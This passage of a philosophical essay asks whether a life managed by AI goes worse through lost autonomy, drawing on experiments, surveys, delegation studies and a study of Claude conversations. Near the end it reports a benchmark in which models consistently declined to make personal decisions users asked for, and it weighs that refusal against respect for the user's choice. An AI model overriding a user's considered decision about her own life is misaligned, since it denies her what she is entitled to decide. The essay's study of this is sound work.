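4. Later she meets both gambles as ordinary lotteries, with nothing to decide, and states what sure sum each is worth to her.

A principal who cared only about the payoffs would value the two lotteries equally. If she instead values the lottery from keeping control at £10 and the one from handing it over at £11.70, control itself must be worth £1.70 to her, because she treated the two as equally good when the first came with control. On average, participants valued the lottery from handing over control about 17 per cent more, and the large majority valued control beyond its effect on their earnings. Overconfidence cannot explain this, because the principal knows that the agent's effort works as well as her own.

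However, the principal's decisions also affect what the agent earns, so she may just like having power over him. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, ran experiments in France and Japan to separate the desire for power from the desires for independence from others and for self-reliance. Participants in both countries valued control, but self-reliance was the only significant motive. This helps defenders of autonomy, because a desire for power over others would not show that people want to run their own lives.

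Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, used a quiz. A participant first looks briefly at each question in her own quiz and in her partner's, and estimates the chance that the person taking it will answer correctly. The payment rule rewards honest estimates. She then makes a series of choices between a bet that pays $20 if she gets a certain question right and one that pays $20 if her partner gets a different question right. She sees her estimates again when she chooses, but not the questions. The two of them take their quizzes after she has made her choices. If she gave herself a 50 per cent chance and her partner 60 per cent, and still bets on herself, she gives up $2 of expected earnings by her own estimates.

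By participants' own estimates, betting on themselves offered the highest expected earnings in 56.4 per cent of decisions, but they bet on themselves in 64.9 per cent. The average participant was willing to sacrifice 8 to 15 per cent of the expected earnings from these bets. In the 2012 working version of the paper, which had 108 participants, mostly students at the University of Delaware, this came to between $0.62 and $1.19.

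The working version also reports that participants bet on themselves much more often than the estimates justified when the two estimates were within ten percentage points of each other, but nearly all of them took the better bet when the gap was more than twenty points. By the stricter of two ways of counting, 45 of the 69 participants who chose consistently gave up no money to keep or avoid control, while 18 gave up money to keep it and 6 gave up money to avoid it.

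### Choosing between equally good options

Someone who bets on her own quiz answer is relying on her own performance, which is not quite the same as making her own choice. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023), in *Intrinsic Preferences for Autonomy*, came closer to Mara's case. They gave each participant ten choices between two lotteries, adjusting the top prize of one lottery each time to estimate the prize at which she would value the two equally. They then offered her a pair of lotteries that she valued equally, so that nobody could choose badly for her, and measured how much she would pay to choose between them herself instead of letting someone else do it.

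Of 1,395 online participants, 54.4 per cent would pay to make the choice themselves, 18.8 per cent would pay nothing either way, and 26.5 per cent would pay to have someone else make it. On average, choosing for oneself accounted for 4 to 5 per cent of the total value participants got from the decision. Small errors in finding the point of indifference could have made choosing practically useful, but Freundt and colleagues put this effect at less than 1 per cent for people whose answers were reasonably consistent.

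These results count against the claim that reluctance to delegate always comes from a belief that others will choose worse. They don't rule out a subtler kind of distrust, since people who learned elsewhere to make their own decisions may go on doing so in a laboratory where nobody can cheat them. They also don't rule out enjoyment as a motive. The experiments hold the money equal but not the pleasure of choosing, so a hedonist can say that participants paid for that pleasure.

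The sums were also small, and in the quiz experiment people readily gave up control once it became expensive. That fits the weaker form of Glover's argument, that people would refuse to delegate for a slight improvement but not for a large one. But we cannot infer from this how much Mara would give up to choose her own husband. A choice of lottery reveals almost nothing about the person who makes it, whereas many people want their marriage or career to reflect their own judgment. They might give up far more than 17 per cent of the benefit to keep those decisions, and experimenters cannot offer them that trade in a laboratory.

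### Would you leave the experience machine?

Researchers can at least use surveys to ask about whole lives. Nozick expected people to refuse his experience machine, and most do. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put the original case to 79 students, and only 16 per cent said they would plug in. The machine takes away real decisions along with real friends and achievements, so defenders of autonomy have reason to care why people refuse it.

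The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people were reluctant to give up the life they already had, whether or not it was real. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he told some students nothing about their real life, others that they were really in a maximum security prison, and others that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

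Weijers objected that this only reverses the bias, since life in the machine is now the familiar one. He imagined a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and who had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Boris must now settle permanently in one or the other. He will forget having chosen, and his new life will be very different from the respondent's own. Rowland's *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017) kept most of this story but made the two lives equally happy.

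| Survey | Choice | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Enter the machine or stay in reality | 16% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or leave for an unknown life | 46% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or leave for prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or leave for Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers | Boris, with far more enjoyment in the machine | 54.5% |
| Rowland | Boris, with equal enjoyment in both | 10% |

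Half of De Brigard's students said they would stay in the machine even if a life of wealth was waiting outside. They would have chosen to leave if contact with reality mattered to them above everything else. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard again argues that status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are, may explain much of people's reluctance to plug in. His samples were small, though, with only 24 students in the prison version. Attachment to a familiar life also need not be irrational. Someone who leaves the machine leaves everyone she loves, and it would be strange if she felt nothing for them, even if they are simulations.

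Weijers's surveys allow a rough estimate of how much the status quo matters. In an earlier round, 48 per cent of respondents recommended the machine when Boris had always lived in reality, and 60 per cent did when he had spent half his life in the machine. This 12-point difference is much smaller than the gap of nearly 40 points between Weijers's two results in the table. The larger gap also reflects other changes to the story, including whether respondents choose for themselves or advise somebody else.

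The machine in that earlier round let people make real autonomous decisions, while in the later version they only felt as if they were deciding. If people cared a great deal about deciding for real, support for the machine should have been much lower in the later round. It fell from 60 per cent to 54.5 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups of about a hundred. However, the change was a single sentence in a long story, and many respondents may have given it little thought.

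Rowland explains that Weijers's majority does not vindicate hedonism, because someone may think reality is good in itself and still advise Boris to take the machine if so much extra pleasure outweighs it. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose reality for Boris. The form had no option for "it makes no difference", but only one of the 73 said, when explaining their answer, that they would have chosen it.

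This is strong evidence that most people are not hedonists about wellbeing. It is weaker evidence about autonomy, because Boris's real life also includes actual friends and achievements, which a managed life like Mara's has too. A survey about her case would have to keep Boris in reality in both lives and change only who makes his decisions.

### Handing choices to AI

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people in Britain and the United States and showed them three AI advisers' responses to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. One adviser recommended the option that the participant's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same option for reasons the participant cared less about. The third appealed to the values the participant ranked higher but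 recommended the other option.

Participants then said which adviser, if any, they would use for new tasks. They turned down all three in 12 per cent of choices about whom to consult. When the adviser would act on their behalf, they turned down all three in 38 per cent of choices, so in the other 62 per cent they were willing, at least hypothetically, to let one act for them. When they only wanted advice, they most often picked the adviser that shared their reasons but disagreed with the option their values favoured. One explanation is that they wanted help thinking a question through and expected to make up their own minds, which is how Mara uses her manager in the advised variant.

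How much people want to delegate also depends on the kind of task. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of a task they would want AI to do if it could do the whole task. The survey covered 45 tasks, and each person judged nine. People wanted to hand over more in communication and travel than in mental health, physical health and professional matters.

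Those who trusted the AI more wanted it to do more, as the distrust explanation predicts. But people who worried that their lives would become less exciting or fulfilling wanted it to do less, even after the researchers controlled for trust. Distrust is therefore probably not the whole explanation here either, though a hedonist would also regret a less exciting life. Of those who wanted the AI involved at all, about two-thirds described it as helping or working alongside them, and nearly half wanted it to carry out the task itself (an answer could count as both). Only 9 per cent explicitly asked to keep a right of review or the final say, although others may have taken that for granted.

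Neither study told participants that the AI would choose better than they would, so some may have refused because they doubted its competence. Booking a flight is also not much like choosing a career. According to *Don't patronize me!*, earlier research on forecasting found that people were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted outcomes far better than they could, unless they could have some small effect on the result. The article attributes this to a preference for authorship, but people who doubt an algorithm may also want to be able to correct it. A forecast also has a right answer that doesn't depend on who makes it.

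A sharper test would combine the two approaches by giving people personal choices that matter to them, convincing them that an AI would do at least as well by their own standards, and measuring what they would give up to choose for themselves. It could show how much of their reluctance to let the AI choose remains when they have no reason to expect a worse result.

### From wanting to decide to benefiting from it

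Weijers and Nicholls (2018) describe the usual argument from the experience machine, which is that nearly all reasonable people would choose reality, so reality matters to them for its own sake. They reject both claims because people's answers change so much once the status quo no longer favours reality. But even if a perfect experiment established that nearly everyone values deciding for its own sake, it would not follow that deciding is good for them. Some drivers pay extra for a number plate with their initials on it, but we don't conclude from this that such plates are part of what makes a life go well.

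On a desire theory, a person's life goes better when she gets what she wants for its own sake, so if she wants to make her own decisions in this way, making them benefits her. The woman who gives up $2 to bet on herself gets something worth more to her than $2. A hedonist would say that she gains only if she enjoys it enough. On an objective list theory, her willingness to pay does not make autonomy good for her, and she would benefit from it just as much if she had paid nothing. Owens and colleagues think that people are plainly worse off when they lose money through overconfidence, but that it is unclear whether they are worse off when they give up money because they prefer control.

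Rowland's survey avoids part of this difficulty because it asks what would be best for Boris, not what the respondent wants. The answers are therefore judgments about wellbeing, so an objectivist can treat wide agreement as some evidence. But common judgments can still be wrong, and philosophers dispute whether the answers of people with no training in philosophy should count as much as those of experts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* discusses this objection.

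About a quarter of Freundt's participants would have paid to avoid choosing between two lotteries they liked equally. If they wanted this for its own sake, a desire theorist must also accept that they were better off when someone else chose, even though the result was no better. An objectivist who counts autonomy as a good can say that these people lost a little of something good, but cannot use their choices to prove it.

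## Whether a better-managed life under AI would go worse

Suppose an AI manages Mara's life. It goes through job openings, leases and dating profiles far faster than she could, and picks her career, her home and her partner. Everything in her life except her autonomy goes better as a result.

The evidence on whether a real AI could do this is mixed. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) found that people who did not know the source rated self-discipline advice from leading AI models above even the top-rated comments on the discussion site Reddit. But people may like advice that does little for them. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people readily took personal advice from AI assistants but their wellbeing did not improve. It attributes this to training methods that reward answers people like at the time, even when a good mentor would have disagreed.

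How Mara came to have a manager could also affect the rest of her life. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) compares unemployed people with retired people, whose wellbeing is very different although neither group has a job. It suggests that choice explains much of this difference, since unemployment is involuntary by definition and people who were forced to retire look more like the unemployed. People forced to retire may also be poorer or in worse health, which could account for part of the difference. An imposed manager might therefore have to make up for a good deal of unhappiness before it improved Mara's life. But the case assumes that her life has improved, and the question is what she would still have lost.

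### Verdicts on the four variants

The table shows whether Mara loses anything on each view. The last row is about a separate question, whether anyone wrongs her.

| View | Imposed | Hidden | Delegated | Advised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | No loss | No loss | No loss | No loss |
| Desire theory | Loss if she wants to run her own life | Loss if she wants that, or wants not to be deceived | No loss if she wants a manager | No loss |
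| Agency (Hurka) | Large loss | Smaller loss | Large loss | Little loss |
| Practical judgment (Aristotle) | Large loss | Smaller loss | Large loss | Little loss |
| Autonomy among worthwhile options (Raz) | Loss | Loss, because the manager sets her options | Depends on how much she still decides | Depends on who sets her options |
| Endorsement (Dworkin's original view) | No loss if she endorses what she gets | No loss if her endorsement is genuine | No loss | No loss |
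| Autonomy as an objective good (Wall) | Large loss | Loss | Loss | Little loss |
| Respect (Kant and Darwall) | Wronged | Wronged | Not wronged while she can dismiss the AI | Not wronged |

Hybrid theories agree with Dworkin if they count a good only when the person endorses it and leave autonomy off the list of goods. They agree with Wall if they list autonomy and count goods even when the person does not value them.

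Hurka's and Aristotle's arguments, like Mill's, surprisingly favour the hidden manager over the one Mara appointed, because with the hidden one she still makes up her own mind. *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?*, a recent essay from the Cosmos Institute, which funds and trains people who build AI, has a similar problem. It describes technologies that augment people's faculties, configure their choices, simulate their judgment by proposing answers, or replace their judgment by acting for them. It considers the first two kinds safer for autonomy than the last two, because people who receive ready-made answers get less practice at deliberating. On this ranking, an AI that secretly arranges which vacancies Mara sees should worry us less than one that openly recommends a job. That seems the wrong way round, since she can only argue with the influence she knows about. The essay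 does warn about outsiders who structure people's choices, for example through autoplay, but that worry is about who is in control, not how much people deliberate.

A managed life passes Dworkin's original test if the person living it endorses it, because he asked what she thinks of her life, not who arranged it. But an AI might make the test easier to pass by changing what Mara approves of. Another essay, the Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude*, asks how we could know whether people's satisfaction reflects real wellbeing or desires that the system produced. Dworkin counts only genuine endorsement. If that means approval that would survive learning where it came from, there may be nobody who can tell Mara how an AI produced hers. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) notes that we do not currently know why AI systems based on neural networks produce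 the outputs they do. If Mara's husband praised a job until she came to like it, she could at least ask him why he praised it.

Raz's verdict depends on who sets the options. In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, Danaher applies Raz's three conditions to software that picks films, plans journeys or sends messages for people. Someone who always follows the one recommendation she is given, without understanding it, may not be acting on reasons she can grasp, although she may understand well why she trusts the assistant. Her range of options may improve, because an assistant can cut ten thousand job advertisements, more than anyone could read, to a dozen.

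Danaher finds the independence condition the most challenging. Suppose Mara's assistant shows her twelve jobs that match criteria she gave it, while her neighbour's assistant shows him the same twelve because employers secretly paid for the places. Both have the same good options, but the employers are influencing the neighbour's choice. Danaher concludes that there is no hard and fast answer to whether assistants threaten autonomy. He advises people to avoid an assistant when they have few options to sort through and object to the motives of the company behind it.

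On the respect view, nobody wrongs Mara by managing her life at her request. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written partly by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that AI should help people flourish on terms they set for themselves. It similarly distinguishes "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to bring their actions into line with their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. If Mara tells the AI what she wants from life and leaves it to work out how to get it, her delegation is clearly consented guidance. If she tells it to run her life however it thinks best, she has consented, but the AI also defines the goals, so it is unclear which description fits.

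Mara's consent also matters less over time if she loses the ability to withdraw it. Buijsman and colleagues report a study in which students gave better feedback on one another's work with prompts from an AI. When the researchers took the prompts away, the students' comments became shorter and more generic. After twenty years with an AI manager, Mara might still have the right to dismiss it but be afraid to do so.

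### Delegation and two kinds of autonomous life

If Mara appoints the AI to make her decisions, whether she loses autonomy depends on which of Feinberg's two conceptions we use. She has an autonomously chosen life, but she is not living autonomously, because she no longer makes her own decisions.

*Autonomy and Options* requires autonomous living, and a case where Mara cannot back out supports Wall on this. Suppose she signs an irrevocable contract with the AI at twenty-two and longs to get out of it at forty. If an autonomous choice at the start were enough, she would be living a fully autonomous life at forty, which is hard to believe. But her initial choice should make some difference to her autonomy. If officials had imposed the same AI manager on her sister and the two led identical lives, Mara would still seem to have more autonomy.

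In the delegated variant, Mara can dismiss the AI. She plausibly still directs her life by keeping it if she knows what it has decided, sometimes considers the alternatives and would step in if she disagreed. The Cosmos Institute essay on mediation makes a similar point about pilots, who supervise an autopilot and still know how to fly, although an autopilot does not choose where the plane goes. But if Mara has not thought about the arrangement for twelve years, her power to end it adds little to her control over what her life is about.

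The length of the delegation matters too. Wall notes that what is best for a person's autonomy over a few years may not be best for it over her lifetime, and he gives priority to the lifetime. Suppose Mara's mother dies, and for eighteen months Mara lets the AI make decisions she would otherwise have made in a panic or not at all. She has less autonomy during those months, but perhaps more over her life as a whole, because she avoids years of living with a bad decision.

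Delegating small things can even increase autonomy straight away. Danaher cites research by Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir, who found that people short of money or time think less well about everything else. A single father with two jobs who leaves his bills, forms and appointments to an assistant may have more attention to give to how he wants to bring up his children. The problem for Wall's view comes from long-term delegation of the main decisions of a life.

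### How much autonomy has to be worth

Mara's life may be better overall even if she loses autonomy. Suppose her other goods are worth 60 if she runs her own life and 75 if the AI runs it. Suppose also that her autonomy, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.9 on her own and 0.2 under the AI, which is above 0 because she appointed the AI and still makes small decisions. These numbers are invented to show what the comparison depends on.

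One approach adds autonomy to the other goods. If full autonomy is worth k points, her own life is worth 60 + 0.9k and the managed life 75 + 0.2k. Her own life is better if 0.7k is greater than 15, which means k must be more than about 21.4. At that weight, autonomy would supply roughly a quarter of the total value of her own life, which is a lot for one good but not absurd. If the autonomy she has in her own life is worth 20 points, k is about 22, and her own life is better by less than a point.

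Another approach treats autonomy as a condition on how much the other goods are worth to her:

wellbeing = goods × (1 − m + m × autonomy)

Here m is the share of the goods' value that depends on autonomy, from 0, where autonomy makes no difference, to 1, where the goods are worth nothing to someone with no autonomy. Her own life is worth 60 − 6m and the managed life 75 − 60m, so her own life is better when m exceeds about 0.28.

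The claim that more than a quarter of a good's value depends on autonomy is more plausible for a marriage than for good health. If half of Mara's goods are things like health and comfort, which do not depend on autonomy at all, then more than about 56% of the value of the other half has to depend on it.

The comparison changes if the AI only gives advice. Suppose Mara rejects a few good recommendations, so that her other goods are worth 72 instead of 75, but her autonomy stays at 0.8.

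| Life | Other goods | Autonomy | k = 10 | k = 30 | m = 0.1 | m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own | 60 | 0.9 | 69 | 87 | 59.4 | 57 |
| Managed | 75 | 0.2 | 77 | 81 | 69 | 45 |
| Advised | 72 | 0.8 | 80 | 96 | 70.6 | 64.8 |

The advised life scores highest in all four columns. It beats the managed life whenever k exceeds 5 or m exceeds about 0.07. Her own life beats the advised one only if k exceeds 120, and never does under the multiplying formula. People who disagree strongly about the value of autonomy could therefore agree that Mara should take advice, provided that she actually weighs it. If she starts accepting every recommendation unread, her autonomy falls towards 0.2 and she is back in the managed life.

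The managed life also looks better as the AI improves. If the AI raised Mara's other goods to 120, her own life would be better only if k were above about 86, or m above about 0.67. If it raised them above 270, the managed life would be better on the multiplying formula even if m were 1. Anyone who lets other goods outweigh autonomy should expect that a good enough manager could make up for the loss of autonomy, unless it left Mara with none.

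A view that gives autonomy absolute priority avoids this. It compares the two lives' autonomy first and considers other goods only to break a tie, so Mara's own life, with 0.9 for autonomy against 0.2, is better however good the managed life is in other ways. The Cosmos Institute's essay *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* comes close to this view. It sets out several arguments for letting AI decide: people neglect large and distant problems, are confused about morality, fail to coordinate, and choose badly even by their own standards. It answers that a good life is a practice of self-authorship, not a set of outcomes, and that gains elsewhere cannot compensate for losing the capacity to be the author of one's life.

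Part of the essay's argument is that some goods are too different in kind to measure on one scale. But if autonomy and health cannot be compared, it does not follow that autonomy always takes priority, because giving it absolute priority is itself an extreme comparison. It implies that Mara should refuse an AI that would end a lifetime of severe pain if accepting it would lower her autonomy from 0.90 to 0.89. It also favours her own life over the advised one, because her autonomy is 0.9 in the first and 0.8 in the second.

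A more moderate version would give autonomy priority only up to some minimum, say 0.5. It would rule out the managed life and allow the advised one, but its defender would have to explain why a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 matters so much more than a fall from 0.9 to 0.8.

### What people hand over to AI

Whether people keep weighing the advice they take from AI is partly an empirical question. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. They could seldom observe disempowerment directly, so they mainly measured the potential for it, for example when a user left moral judgments or important personal decisions to the AI. To protect users' privacy,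 Claude models rated the conversations, and over 95 per cent of the ratings were within one level of a human rater's on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare. Anthropic reported severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, distorted value judgments in about 1 in 2,100, and distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. Mild cases of each were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential of some kind in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about health, and less than 1 per cent of those about software. The risk is therefore highest in the parts of life that Mara's manager takes over.

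Some users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages, over fifty to a hundred exchanges or more, and Claude told them how many hours to wait before replying. Anthropic stresses that these people were not passively manipulated, since they kept asking what to do and usually accepted the answer. This is much closer to the delegated version of Mara's case than to the hidden one. A few regretted it, and said of a message they had sent that "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent of conversations, and signs that they had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent. They regard these figures as minimums, because people who regret following advice may never tell the AI.

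How to interpret the figures depends on one's view of autonomy. For Sharma and colleagues, deferring to an AI is harmless in itself and becomes disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgments or actions that do not fit a person's values. On this view, a perfect manager that Mara appointed would not disempower her. Even an imposed manager might not, if it followed her values and she knew what it was doing. This view is close to what Enoch calls non-alienation, but it leaves out his other concern, that the decision be one's own to make. On Wall's conception of autonomous living, handing over the decision is already a loss, even if the message is exactly what the user would have wanted to say. How often people delegate therefore matters more on Wall's conception than how often they regret it.

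Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favorably than conversations in general. Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but stayed high when users had come to believe something false. A person's approval at the time is therefore poor evidence of the considered endorsement that Dworkin had in mind. The share of rated conversations with this potential for disempowerment also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers cannot say why, but the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed.

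Young people may lose more than adults by letting AI manage their lives. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on how people interact with computers, reports a concern that AI can cut short the exploration through which people work out who they are, and supply a generic story instead. An AI that manages an adult's life can at least follow the values she already has, but a fifteen-year-old has few settled values, so the AI would help form the ones by which she later judged it.

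### Whether a machine can subject someone to its will

Many people object to being managed because they do not want to live under somebody else's will. It is unclear whether this objection applies to management by a machine. A tide table determines when a sailor leaves harbour, but it has no will for her to live under.

Most AI systems, though, have owners with their own aims. Danaher notes that companies build most assistants for profit, and that a few large companies control much of the technology. They can also keep adjusting what each user sees in response to what she does, which the legal scholar Karen Yeung calls "hypernudging". Danaher thinks we should keep this in perspective, because the Church once had far more influence over how ordinary Europeans lived, and because it is easier to hold companies to account when only a few are responsible.

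Neither point is very reassuring. People used to live under someone else's control, but that is no reason to accept it now. Holding a company to account requires knowing what it has done, and personalisation makes that harder. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, observes that if a system steers everyone in a different way, people have no shared experience to compare and complain about. Everyone can see a health warning on a bottle, but Mara could not easily discover that her assistant mentions her weight more often than her neighbour's assistant mentions his.

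Koralus suggests asking whose agent the AI is. A government may put gruesome pictures on cigarette packets, but few smokers would pay for an assistant that showed them such pictures against their wishes. If an assistant does things its user would never have asked for, it is probably serving somebody else. Even if an assistant served Mara faithfully, the company that owned it could change it without asking her, which could leave her dependent on the company much as Pettit's servant depends on his master's mood. Koralus therefore wants users to own their systems and be able to prevent unauthorised changes.

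An AI might also have a will of its own, like Mogensen's Artemis, who acts on her own judgments without having feelings. If Mara's manager were like that and pursued its own idea of a good life for her, she would be subject to its will much as she would be to a person's, but not if it only worked out how to carry out her wishes.

Whether the AI has a will may matter less than it seems. Wall suggests that acting on one's own will is more fundamental to autonomy than avoiding subjection to someone else's, since circumstances can also leave a person with no real choice. If so, Mara loses the same control over her career whether or not the AI managing it has a will. Subjection may still make things worse for her. Wall thinks the extra harm depends on the relationship, so it would be small if the AI were like a tax office and greater if she talked to it every evening as a friend. Whether the AI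 has a will also affects whom she can blame. If it has none, it cannot owe her an apology, but the officials who imposed it on her still owe her one.

### Assistants that leave the judgment to the user

People who build AI cannot settle how much autonomy is worth, but they can make it easier or harder for users to keep it. Koralus thinks that without AI, people may find modern life too complicated to act effectively in, but that if they let AI frame all their choices, they risk what he calls "autocomplete for life". He proposes an assistant that behaves like a good philosophy tutor, who raises questions the student should be able to answer rather than steering the student towards a conclusion. He holds that a judgment remains a person's own if it would survive the relevant questions, whoever raised them.

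Suppose Mara is about to accept a job in another city. An assistant of this kind might ask how often she expects to see her father, and whether she would still want the job if it paid what she earns now. If she changes her mind after thinking about her answers, the new decision is hers, even though she would never have thought of the questions herself. A critic can reply that whoever chooses the questions has a lot of influence. Koralus accepts that a tutor's own opinions affect which questions come up, and that a sophist can ask questions too. He answers that the assistant must itself be trying to find the truth, but a user would find that hard to check.

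Buijsman and colleagues focus on whether users can tell when to overrule an AI. A radiologist can see when a patient has breathed during a scan and knows not to trust the image. An AI usually gives no such sign when it goes wrong, so people rely on it too much or too little. Their recommendations include warnings about likely failures, a clear division of work between person and system, and deliberate pauses that prompt people to consider what they value. They accept that some losses are harmless. For example, a programmer who forgets how to write code unaided may not mind if she produces better programs with AI. They regard losing control over one's decisions and values as much more serious. If Mara's manager never failed, she would not need the warnings, but the pauses might still help her keep making up her own mind.

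Designers have to decide what an assistant should do when a user wants it to choose for her. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether AI models decline to make important life decisions, such as whether to quit a job, for users who say they will act on the answer. In early trials the models declined so consistently that the researchers added reasons for the model to decide, such as the user being under stress. They argue that current models should not make such decisions in a single short exchange, and that doing so could make the user less the source of her own actions. The first reason would not apply to Mara's manager, which knows her well and chooses better than she does.

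The remaining reason leads to a conflict between promoting autonomy and respecting it. Suppose Mara has thought about it and wants the AI to choose her next job. If the AI refuses, she keeps exercising her judgment, which Aristotle would welcome. But the AI also overrides her decision about how to run her own life, supposedly for her own good, which should make a defender of autonomy uneasy. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose between an assistant that does what they ask, one that thinks a problem through with them, and one that challenges them. The challenging version must give its reasons, and the user can overrule it. On the respect view this is the right policy, since Mara may choose the assistant that does what she asks. If autonomy is part of a good life, she may be making a mistake, but the AI could properly do no more than tell her so.
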